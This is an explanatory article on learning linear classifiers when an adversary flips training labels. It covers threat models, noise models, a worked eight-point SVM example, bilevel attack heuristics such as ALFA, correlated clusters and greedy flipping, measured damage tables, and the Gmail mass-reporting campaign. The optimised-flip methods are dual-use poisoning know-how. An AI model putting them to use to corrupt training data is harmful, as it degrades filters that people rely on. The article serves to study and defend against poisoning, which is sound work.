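# Learning linear classifiers when an adversary has flipped a limited number of training labels

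## Linear classifiers, separable data and wrong labels

A linear classifier sorts things into two classes by adding up weighted measurements and checking whether the total passes a threshold. Some spam filters work this way. A training algorithm computes the weights from labeled examples, so the classifier's accuracy depends on those labels being correct. Adversarial label noise is the worst case of wrong labels, in which an adversary chooses which examples to mislabel, up to a fixed number, and whoever trains the classifier receives only the altered data.

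### Points, labels and hyperplanes

A training example consists of a vector x of d numbers, called its features, and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of classifying short texts by whether they are about sports. Each word in the dictionary has its own coordinate in x, which is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise, so d can exceed 100,000.

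A linear classifier has a vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and a constant b. It returns sign(w·x + b), where w·x multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds up the products. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and a flat surface of dimension d − 1 in general. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. Theorists often eliminate b by giving every example an extra coordinate equal to 1, which turns b into one more weight.

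A training set is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the +1 examples on one side and all the −1 examples on the other. In symbols, some w and b satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every example i.

In a small example, four points at (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the label +1, and their mirror images at (−2, 0), (−3, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have the label −1. The vertical axis separates the two groups. So do infinitely many other lines, because a small tilt or shift of the axis touches none of the points. Penn State's course notes *Support Vector Machines* give the usual reason for preferring some of these lines to others, which is that if a line runs very close to a point, a slight movement of that point puts it on the wrong side.

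The margin, γ, is the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest example. The vertical axis has a margin of 2, and no other separating line has a larger one. *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James and colleagues, 2023), describes the hyperplane with the largest margin as the mid-line of the widest slab that fits between the classes.

The size of the margin γ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes the margin ten times larger but doesn't change the problem. Theorems therefore use the ratio R/γ, where R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data. In the eight-point picture, R is √10, or about 3.16, and the ratio is about 1.6.

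### Finding a separator when every label is right

When the data are separable and every label is correct, finding a linear classifier is easy. If some w and b satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every example, then dividing both by the smallest of these n values leaves the hyperplane unchanged and gives yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. These n linear inequalities in d + 1 unknowns form a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) points out that the program either yields a separator or certifies that none exists.

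An older method is the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. It starts from w = 0, finds an example that the current w misclassifies, adds yx to w, and repeats until w classifies every example correctly. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the data with margin γ, the Perceptron needs at most (R/γ)² corrections. To prove this, let w* be the unit vector at right angles to that hyperplane. Each correction raises w·w* by at least γ. It also raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the algorithm only corrects when y(w·x) ≤ 0. After T corrections, γT ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√T, so T ≤ (R/γ)². For the eight points the bound is 2.5, so the Perceptron makes at most two corrections.

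Both methods stop at any separator they find, whereas the support vector machine (SVM) finds the one with the largest margin. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) formulates this as minimising ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for all i. At the optimum the margin equals 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the largest margin. This quadratic program has a unique solution, determined only by the examples lying exactly at the margin, which are called support vectors. In the picture they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and deleting the other six points would not move the line.

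The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its classifiers are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For hyperplanes in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Lines in the plane, for instance, have VC dimension 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any set of four points. Without further assumptions, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d.

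A wide margin can make up for a high dimension, because the error bound for the maximum-margin SVM depends on (R/γ)² and n but not on d. The dictionary for the sports texts has more than 100,000 words, but *Understanding Machine Learning* estimates that (R/γ)² is below 10,000 because a few dozen well-chosen words should be enough to identify the topic.

The VC dimension also affects whether wrong labels can be detected. If a training set has only d + 1 points and they do not all lie on one hyperplane, every labelling of it is separable, so some linear classifier fits the data even when labels are wrong. Detecting errors requires many more examples than that, or a margin.

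### What one wrong label does

The clean labels are the labels before anyone tampers with them, and the observed labels are the ones the learner receives. Changing one of the eight labels can have two different effects.

Suppose first that (3, 0) is labeled −1. It lies halfway between (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are both labeled +1. The value of w·x + b at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so if both ends are positive, the midpoint is too. No line can therefore classify all three points correctly. The linear program and the maximum-margin SVM have no solution, and the Perceptron runs forever, so the trainer at least knows that something is wrong.

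Now suppose that (3, 0) keeps its clean label and (3, 1) is labelled −1 instead. This time a line can separate the two classes, and the SVM returns x₁ − 3x₂ = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The line has turned about 72 degrees from the vertical axis, and the margin has dropped from 2 to 0.32. A new point at (1, 1), which is +1 under the original rule, is now classified as −1. James and colleagues illustrate the same fragility with correct data, where adding one observation turns the maximum-margin hyperplane sharply and leaves it only a tiny margin.

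Training error is the fraction of observed labels that a classifier contradicts. Error on clean data is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong answer on a fresh, correctly labelled example. The tilted line has a training error of zero, while the true classifier, written h*, contradicts one observed label in eight. Choosing between them by training error would therefore select the tilted line, even though h* has the lower error on clean data.

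### The hinge loss

When no hyperplane fits all the observed labels, the obvious approach is to choose the one that contradicts the fewest. Cortes and Vapnik considered this but chose a different method because the problem is NP-complete in general, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known. The problem is hard partly because the number of mistakes stays constant as a hyperplane moves and changes only when it crosses an example, so a small movement usually doesn't show which direction is better. A search can also stop at a hyperplane that is better than all its neighbours but still far from the best.

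The standard substitute is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It is zero when y(w·x + b) is at least 1, meaning the example is on the correct side with room to spare, and it rises linearly as y(w·x + b) falls below 1. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never less than the number of mistakes. The hinge loss is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and ordinary optimisation methods can find it efficiently. The soft-margin SVM minimises λ‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, where the user chooses λ > 0 to set how much a wide margin counts against fitting every label.

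The eight points illustrate this trade-off when (3, 1) again has the wrong label. The vertical axis, with w = (½, 0) and b = 0, has a hinge loss of 2.5 on that example and zero on the rest, an average of 0.31. The tilted line has zero hinge loss, but its ‖w‖² is 10, compared with 0.25 for the vertical axis. Of these two lines, the vertical axis has the lower soft-margin SVM objective once λ exceeds about 0.032. A wide margin can therefore outweigh a false label without any step to find and remove that label.

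The drawback is that a single wrong label adds more to the total loss the farther its example lies from the boundary. With the vertical axis as the boundary, a mistake at (3, 0) adds 2.5 and one at (30, 0) adds 16. Distant examples therefore have more influence on which classifier is chosen, and an adversary can exploit this. Capping the loss at 1 per example gives what *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the ramp loss, but the cap destroys convexity and makes the minimisation intractable again.

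### Where wrong labels come from

Many wrong labels are accidents. *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (2020) mentions items misidentified during data collection and programming errors made while preparing the data. Balcan and Haghtalab give the example of people who sometimes misjudge whether social media posts are fit to publish.

Other wrong labels are deliberate. A spam filter may learn from messages that users have marked, and some of those users may be spammers (Talwar, 2020, *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*). The same risk applies to any system that learns from "Report Spam" or "Report Inappropriate Content" buttons, or from answers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Gmail's defences, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four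 large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammer groups reported huge quantities of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Gmail's filter at the time combined several systems, including a large linear classifier.

The spam case fits the theory imperfectly. A spammer who marks a message as harmless may well have written it too, in which case they control the features as well as the label. Label noise in the strict sense changes only the labels, so a dishonest annotator labeling someone else's data is a closer fit.

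Talwar also distinguishes two situations that look alike in a training set. In the first, no linear rule is accurate, and some correctly labelled examples fall on the wrong side of every good hyperplane. The sensible goal is then low error on all the data. In the second, a linear rule does hold and the exceptions are wrong labels. Fitting them has no value, so the goal is low error on the uncorrupted data alone. Assuming that the clean labels are separable puts a problem in the second situation.

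### The question of repair

Laxman, Mittal and Venkatesan (2013), in *Error Correction in Learning using SVMs*, treat the problem as error correction, where the goal is to recover the original data from a version with altered labels, given an upper limit on the number of alterations and some regularity in the original. They compare it to coding theory, where a sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors in transmission. In a training set, the redundancy has to come from the data itself, in that a single hyperplane accounts for all the clean labels. The question is how many of the flipped labels the learner can correct if the clean labels were separable and an adversary flipped at most k of the n.

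Suppose the learner receives the eight points with (3, 1) marked −1 and knows that at most one label is false. There are then nine candidates for the clean labels, namely the observed set and the eight sets that differ from it in one label. Five of the nine are not separable, so the learner can discard them. It cannot choose between the other four using separability alone. Their largest possible margins are 0.32, 0.35, 0.39 and 2. If the learner also knows that the clean data had a margin of at least 0.5, it can rule out all but the last, which is the true set of labels.

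## What the adversary may do and what counts as success

In the eight-point example, the learner was given a limit of one false label. Such a limit is part of a threat model, which specifies what the adversary can see, what it can change, and how to score the result.

### The game

Work on adversarial labels usually describes the corruption as a game with four steps.

1. A random process produces n examples from some distribution, and the true classifier h* gives each one its clean label.
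2. The adversary looks at all n examples and flips at most k labels. The features stay as they are.
3. The learner receives the examples with their observed labels, without any hint of which ones are false, and trains a classifier.
4. An evaluation compares the result with h*.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced a game of this form in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, where the adversary can replace whole examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from random examples. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, calls the version above, in which only labels change, "nasty classification noise".

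In the model of Bshouty and colleagues, the adversary knows the sample, the distribution behind it, the true classifier and the learning algorithm. It doesn't know the outcomes of the algorithm's random choices, because the learner makes those after the adversary flips the labels. Few real attackers know this much, and a dishonest annotator may see only one batch of the data. The assumption is still useful because a guarantee against this adversary also holds against one that knows less.

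Hiding the training set from the adversary gives little protection in principle. An adversary that cannot see the sample has to commit to a rule in advance, such as flipping the label of every message that mentions a certain product. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any algorithm that copes with every such rule using n examples can be made to cope with an adversary that sees the whole sample. The learner collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on n examples picked from it at random. For label flips, the larger sample needs on the order of n⁴/ε⁴ examples, where ε is the permitted change in the algorithm's behaviour. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹² examples, which is too many for a practical defence.

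### Three ways to write the budget

The simplest budget is the number of labels the adversary may flip, k. Dividing k by the number of training labels, n, gives the flip rate, η = k/n. Limiting k is equivalent to limiting η for a fixed training set, but the two limits describe different adversaries as the training set grows. A fixed k describes someone who can submit at most 50 false reports, which make up 5% of 1,000 labels but only 0.05% of 100,000. A fixed η describes a group that makes up 5% of the annotators, because its share of the labels stays at 5% as the project collects more.

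Many theorems use a slightly looser definition of η, in which the number of corrupted examples follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn. At η = 5% and n = 1,000, this number averages 50 and usually falls between 36 and 64.

Neither k nor η depends on how the examples are divided between the classes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are spam, labeled +1, and the other 950 are harmless, labeled −1. At η = 5%, the adversary can flip 50 labels, which is enough to mark every spam message as harmless. The observed data then contain a single class, and a classifier that always returns −1 fits them perfectly. If the classes had 500 messages each, the same 50 flips would leave at least 450 correct labels in each class.

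For this reason, Laxman and colleagues express the budget as a fraction ρ of the smaller class. If that class makes up a share β of the data, the adversary may flip at most ρβn labels. They require ρ < 1 because otherwise one class could lose all its examples. In the spam data, ρ = 0.8 allows 40 flips, so at least ten spam messages keep their label.

The same ρ can correspond to very different flip rates. Laxman and colleagues set ρ = 0.75 in all tests of their majority-vote repair method. On the w1a benchmark, where the smaller class has 72 of the 2,477 training examples, that means 54 flips, or 2.2% of the labels. On a mushroom data set with nearly equal classes, it means about 2,200 flips out of 6,093, or 36%. A claim that a method withstands "75% noise" is hard to interpret unless it states what the 75% is a percentage of.

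The direction of the flips also matters. If all 40 flips in the spam example hit spam messages, the training set has ten spam labels, all correct. If all 40 hit harmless messages, it has 90 spam labels, of which 44% are false. Counting the labels can't distinguish these cases, because the flips also change the class sizes. With a budget of 40, 90 observed spam labels could come from any true number of spam messages between 50 and 130.

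### Three goals

Laxman and colleagues aim to recover the clean training labels. They measure success by the number of training labels still wrong after the repair, not by performance on new data. This is the natural measure when someone needs the labels themselves, for instance to find out which annotator cheated.

Most learning theory aims for low error on clean data. Blanc points out that papers on label noise also measure error as disagreement with the corrupted labels. The difference matters in practice because a test set taken from the observed data contains flipped labels too. At a flip rate of 5%, h* would have about 5% error on such a test set, and a classifier that had learned the pattern in the adversary's flips could have lower error.

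A third goal is to correctly classify one point that the adversary has targeted. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a company that wants a recommendation engine to favour its own product or harm a competitor. Such an adversary doesn't care about the overall error rate. It can use its whole budget to cause an error on one test example, and the learner does not know which one.

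Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at another. Suppose an adversary flips five of 1,000 training labels and the learner still obtains a classifier with 1% error on clean data. If the classifier is about as accurate on the training points as on new ones, replacing all the observed labels with its predictions leaves about ten wrong labels, twice as many as the adversary created. Conversely, a learner that recovers every correct label must still learn a classifier from n correct examples, and that classifier will usually make some errors on new data.

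The gap between average error and targeted error can be much larger. Suppose the feature vectors point in uniformly random directions in 100 dimensions, and the adversary's budget lets it tilt the learned hyperplane by up to 1.8 degrees in any direction. Each tilted hyperplane misclassifies at most 1% of new points. But the adversary can choose its target first and then the tilt, and about a quarter of all points lie close enough to the true boundary for some tilt to misclassify them.

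Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, call this share of points the attackable rate. It is never lower than the ordinary error rate, since the adversary can always leave the data alone. They study an adversary that only adds correctly labelled examples, and even then the attackable rate can be far higher than the error rate. In one of their examples, the true label is negative everywhere on a line segment, and the learner returns the longest positive interval that contains no training example. The overall error is low because the gaps between examples are short. But the adversary can attack any new point by adding examples everywhere else until the gap around that point is the longest one left, so that the learner labels the point positive.

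Balcan and colleagues also distinguish a correct prediction from a stable one. A classifier that always returns −1 is stable, because flipping training labels cannot change its predictions, but it is wrong on every positive example.

### Other kinds of noise

Several standard noise models change only labels. They are easiest to compare by η(x), the probability that an example at the point x receives the wrong label.

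In random classification noise, η(x) equals η everywhere, so chance alone decides which labels flip. In Massart noise, an adversary chooses η(x) separately for each point, up to a limit η below one half. In agnostic noise, only the average of η(x) must be at most η, so the adversary can flip every label in some small region. Random classification noise is therefore a special case of Massart noise, which is a special case of agnostic noise.

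Adversarial label noise is stronger than agnostic noise because the adversary sees the sample before choosing which labels to flip. Blanc and Valiant showed that this difference matters little when data are plentiful. Some papers, including *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022), call the stronger version "agnostic noise" too.

Massart noise is much milder than adversarial noise because it limits the probability of a flip at each point. The correct label is still the more likely one at every x, so a learner that could ask many independent annotators about the same example could trust the majority. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) cites Sloan's 1988 observation that Massart noise is equivalent to selecting a fraction η of the labels at random and letting an adversary choose which of those to flip.

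That restriction has a large effect on running time. With the data scaled to R = 1, the algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues finds a linear classifier with error at most η + ε from roughly 1/(γε)² examples, in polynomial time. That sample size matches the best known for random classification noise. The error counts disagreements with noisy labels, so the bound does not by itself guarantee low error on clean data. When the adversary chooses which labels to flip, the running time of the best known algorithms for data with a margin grows exponentially as the margin or the permitted error shrinks.

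Two further models let the adversary replace an example's features as well as its label. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, each example independently falls under the adversary's control with probability η. The adversary can replace it with any features and any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace.

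The table gives the approximate effect of these differences on 1,000 messages, 50 of them spam, at η = 5%.

| Model | Who picks the positions | What can change there | Possible effect on the 50 spam messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | The label always flips | Two or three lose their label, and about 47 harmless messages gain it |
| Massart noise | Chance | The adversary may flip the label | Two or three lose their label |
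| Agnostic noise | The adversary, before seeing the sample | The label | All lose their label |
| Adversarial label noise | The adversary, after seeing the sample | The label | All lose their label |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The whole example | Two or three disappear, and about 50 invented examples arrive |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the sample | The whole example | All disappear, and 50 invented examples arrive |

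Nasty noise contains all the other models. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes malicious noise as a special case of it, and adversarial label noise is the case in which the adversary leaves the features unchanged. Neither of these two models contains the other. Unlike a label-flipping adversary, a malicious one can invent messages, but it controls only two or three spam messages and so cannot remove the other 47. It can add copies of those 47 with the opposite label, though the learner will then see both labels.

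### Nasty noise compared with malicious noise

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how much an adversary gains by choosing which positions to corrupt depends on whether the learner must succeed on every distribution of examples or only on one it knows.

For learners that must handle every distribution, the malicious and nasty noise models are essentially equivalent. If an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient algorithm reaches error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 5%, the best error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee under malicious noise is about 5.3%, which corresponds to about 10% under nasty noise by this formula.

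The proof treats a nasty corruption as removing some examples and then adding others. A malicious adversary can already add examples. Removing examples has the same effect as drawing the data from a different distribution, and the learner is assumed to work for any distribution. The remaining difference is that a nasty adversary sees the whole sample before corrupting it, and the theorem of Blanc and Valiant covers this difference.

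For a single known distribution, efficient algorithms can tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise. For any constant r, Blanc and colleagues constructed a family of classifiers that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

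In this construction, the labels in one part of the data encode a secret key, which the learner needs to predict the rest. A malicious adversary can add contradictory copies of these examples, but the learner then knows which bits are unreliable, treats them as missing, and decodes the key from the others. A nasty adversary can silently change every 1 in the encoded key to 0, which requires few changes because it contains few 1s. The resulting string of zeros carries no information about the key. This attack only flips labels, so its advantage comes from choosing which labels to flip, not from inventing features.

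The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, so that adding the same point once with each label does not change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below η/2. A malicious adversary needs two additions to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the original example and one to insert the new one. Blanc and colleagues also proved that the factor of two is unavoidable under the same cryptographic assumption.

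These separations concern computing time. With unlimited time, choosing the classifier that contradicts the fewest labels achieves error proportional to η under both models. Blanc and colleagues describe their family of classifiers as artificial, so the large gap is not evidence of a similar gap for linear classifiers.

### What the learner keeps when only labels change

An adversary that flips labels cannot change the distribution of the unlabelled points, as *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) notes. Every feature vector in the training set is genuine, so without relying on the labels, the learner can measure the radius R, see where the points cluster, and compute the distance from any proposed hyperplane to the nearest point.

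There are also finitely many possible clean data sets. With n examples and at most k flips, there are C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) candidates for the clean labels, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n examples. For eight points and one flip, this gives the nine candidates found earlier. For 1,000 points and 50 flips, it gives about 10⁸⁵, far too many to check one by one. If the adversary could replace whole examples, the original features could have been anything, so there would be infinitely many possibilities.

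An adversary that only flips labels cannot change the features, which also limits the damage from each false label. The hinge loss on a falsely labeled example grows with the example's distance from the boundary, and the adversary cannot move the example farther away.

Blanc's results show how much a learner gains when the features are genuine. For deterministic classifiers, the best error that a learner can guarantee is 2η under both adversarial label noise and nasty noise. But a randomised classifier, which may label some points by a weighted coin toss, can get close to η when only labels change, compared with 3η/2 under nasty noise. With enough trustworthy unlabelled examples, the learner can get close to η under nasty noise as well.

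## How attackers choose the labels, and the damage measured

An adversary who can flip k labels must choose which ones. The best choice depends on which classifier the learner will fit to the altered labels, so researchers write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another.

### The two-level problem

Let y stand for the clean labels, z for the observed labels, and h_z for the classifier that the learner trains on z. The adversary's problem has three parts:

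- Choose z to maximise the total loss of h_z on a correctly labelled test set.
- Change at most k labels, so that zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for no more than k of the n training examples.
- Accept that h_z is whatever classifier minimises the learner's own loss on (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ).

The third part is itself an optimisation problem, which the learner solves, so the whole problem is two-level, or bilevel. The adversary cannot hold the classifier fixed while choosing labels, because each choice of z produces a new h_z.

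With only one flip allowed among the eight points of the earlier example, the adversary's best choice is easy to find exactly. Suppose the learner uses the maximum-margin SVM and the test points are spread evenly over the rectangle with corners at (−3, −1) and (3, 1). Flipping (2, 0) moves the line from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2.5, which misclassifies 42% of the test points. Flipping (3, 1) turns the line by 72 degrees and misclassifies 26%. Flipping (3, 0) leaves the SVM without a solution. The other five flips are mirror images of these three, so the adversary does best by flipping one of the two points nearest the boundary.

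Exhaustive search needs one training run for every possible set of flips, and the number of sets grows very quickly. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. At a million training runs per second, the search would still take more than 10¹⁷ years. They note that even the simplest linear two-level problems are NP-hard, so a fast exact method for the general case is unlikely.

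Choosing which labels to flip is easier when the adversary wants to change only one prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that, for a heavily regularised SVM, flipping the most influential labels first is optimal. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that flipping two of the thousands of training labels could change the predicted class of one digit image.

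For attacks meant to raise overall error, researchers mostly use heuristics, which find damaging flips but don't prove that no others would do more damage. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what an ideal adversary could do. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), which applies global optimisation to the two-level problem, makes this point about an earlier attack that nobody had proved optimal.

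### The main heuristics

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) introduced the first attack of this kind on SVMs. The method generates many candidate sets of flips at random and keeps the set that causes the highest test error. The random draws favour examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly and far from its decision boundary. These examples do not affect the clean SVM, but each becomes a large error once its label is flipped.

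Each draw also uses a random hyperplane and favours examples whose clean labels agree with it. Once flipped, these labels all agree with the reverse of that hyperplane, so they pull the classifier in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert built the same idea into an objective function. Their attack, called ALFA, looks for labels z that minimise

L(h_z, z) − L(h_y, z),

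where L(h, z) is the regularised hinge loss of classifier h on the labels z, and h_y is the classifier trained on the clean labels. The first term is small when the new classifier fits the observed labels well. The second is large when the original classifier contradicts them badly. ALFA thus searches for false labels that a different hyperplane can explain.

To make the search tractable, ALFA lets each example carry both labels, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted examples and, with that SVM held fixed, using a linear program to move the flip budget to the examples where it lowers the objective most. The weights settle after five to ten rounds, and the adversary flips the examples with the largest weights on their false labels. The procedure took about three seconds for 300 examples.

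In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015, reposted 2022), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues revised both attacks and added two more. The first, a continuous relaxation, treats labels as real numbers that can vary between +1 and −1. A very small change in the labels usually leaves the set of support vectors the same, so the adversary can compute the resulting change in the SVM by solving a system of linear equations. The adversary can then increase the loss by gradient ascent, retraining the SVM after each step and periodically fully flipping the labels that have moved furthest.

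The second new attack, correlated clusters, searches for flips that do more damage together than separately. It starts with single flips, retrains the SVM to measure the effect of each, and grows them into larger sets by trying random additions, discarding the weakest sets as it goes. When a set exceeds the budget, the attack reverses the flip whose removal leaves the most damage. This takes much more computing time than ALFA because it trains a new SVM for every trial.

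*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a simpler greedy search. At each step, the adversary tries flipping each label not yet flipped, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a separate validation set. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 1,810 training runs this way, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ for exhaustive search. The greedy search never undoes an earlier flip, so it can miss a pair of flips that is harmful only in combination.

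All these attacks assume that the adversary knows the training data and the learning algorithm. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes later work that drops part of this assumption, including a 2017 attack by Zhao and colleagues that transfers to models the adversary cannot inspect.

### Damage from optimised flips

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on a two-dimensional pattern with a straight boundary between the classes. They trained a linear SVM on 100 examples and measured its error on 800 clean test examples. The error was 1.8% without flips. With 20 labels flipped, it rose to 1.9% when the examples were chosen at random, 6.9% when they were the nearest to the boundary, 9.5% when they were the farthest from it, and 21.8% when ALFA chose them, about twelve times the error without flips.

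Flipping the nearest examples had a weak effect here, but flipping the nearest point was the best attack in the eight-point calculation, because the learners differ. A maximum-margin SVM must fit every label, including a false one near the boundary. A soft-margin SVM can leave that example misclassified with a hinge loss only slightly above 1, which often increases the training objective less than moving the line would. Leaving a false label far from the boundary misclassified adds a larger loss.

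The same researchers measured how many labels an adversary must flip in each of ten real data sets to raise a linear SVM's error to 50% on a balanced test set, which is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for six of these data sets, each with 200 training examples.

| Data set | Random flips | Nearest first | Farthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
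| letter | 40.2% | 82.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9% | 72.7% | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| a9a | 43.7% | 72.2% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| gisette | 47.0% | 61.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| dna | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |

For linear classifiers, ALFA has only a small advantage over the farthest-first rule. The farthest-first rule needed fewer flips on four of the ten data sets and the same number on another, and on dna even random flipping needed fewer flips than ALFA. ALFA's optimisation mattered much more for SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set with that kernel, so the RBF results shouldn't be assumed to apply to linear classifiers.

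The flip rate needed against a linear SVM barely changed with the size of the training set. On the acoustic dataset, it was 17.1% with 100 examples, 17.3% with 200 and 17.4% with 300. More data therefore protected against an adversary with a fixed number of flips, but not against one who controlled a fixed share of the labels.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues ran a larger comparison on five real data sets, training on 500 examples from each. At a 20% flip rate, their four optimised attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while the error under random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. Those figures combine linear and RBF classifiers, and the researchers note that farthest-first flips did rather well against the linear ones. Correlated clusters was generally the strongest attack, although ALFA matched it on some data sets with much less computation.

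Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss on 100 examples. Flipping 20% of the training labels, chosen to increase its error, multiplied the average error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling suspicious examples to match their nearest neighbours removed most of the damage.

The sixfold increase in error may partly reflect the small training set. The digit images have 784 features, far more than the 100 training examples, so some hyperplane can almost certainly fit all 20 false labels. With thousands of training images, a hyperplane would have much less freedom to fit false labels. The final error can also still be low after a sixfold increase if the starting error is small, since 1% would rise to only 6%.

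### Random flips reported as attacks

Many experiments described as label-flipping attacks choose which labels to flip at random. For example, Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared three classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), which have ten classes each. They picked images uniformly at random from the 8,000 used for training and replaced each one's label with a random wrong class. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

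| Data set and classifier | No flips | 5% random | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
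| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained on a smooth loss similar to the hinge loss, and the random forest combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. The two linear models lost between five and seven percentage points when 20% of the labels were flipped, while the random forest lost less than one. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. Chance may also explain why the linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST at 20% than at 10%.

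The small losses do not show that any of these models can withstand an adversary. Random replacement leaves the correct class as the most common label in every region of the data and spreads the errors evenly over nine wrong classes. An adversary would concentrate the flips where they support a single wrong boundary.

A defence tested only against random flips can look better than it is. Biggio and colleagues proposed a correction to the SVM's kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples, that assumes each label is flipped independently with the same probability. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested it, the corrected SVM stayed accurate under random flips but still lost much of its accuracy under ALFA, their attack that chooses which labels to flip.

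### Flips chosen again at every step

In an experiment under a different threat model, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) found a much more alarming figure. Their paper, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, covers distributed training, in which several workers supply data to a central server. In a gradient attack, a dishonest worker sends the server false model updates. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi asked how much of the harm of such an attack a worker could cause by changing only labels.

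The attacker in this experiment optimised the label flips. In each pass, it saw the model's current parameters, received a random part of the data, and flipped some of the labels there to push the next update away from the direction the unflipped labels would have given.

In one update of logistic regression, with labels written as 0 and 1, each training example x moves the weights in proportion to (y − p)x, where p is the model's current probability that the label is 1. Changing y from 0 to 1 adds one more x to the sum of these terms. Each flip's effect on that update is therefore independent of the other flips, so the attacker can score flips one by one without solving the two-level problem.

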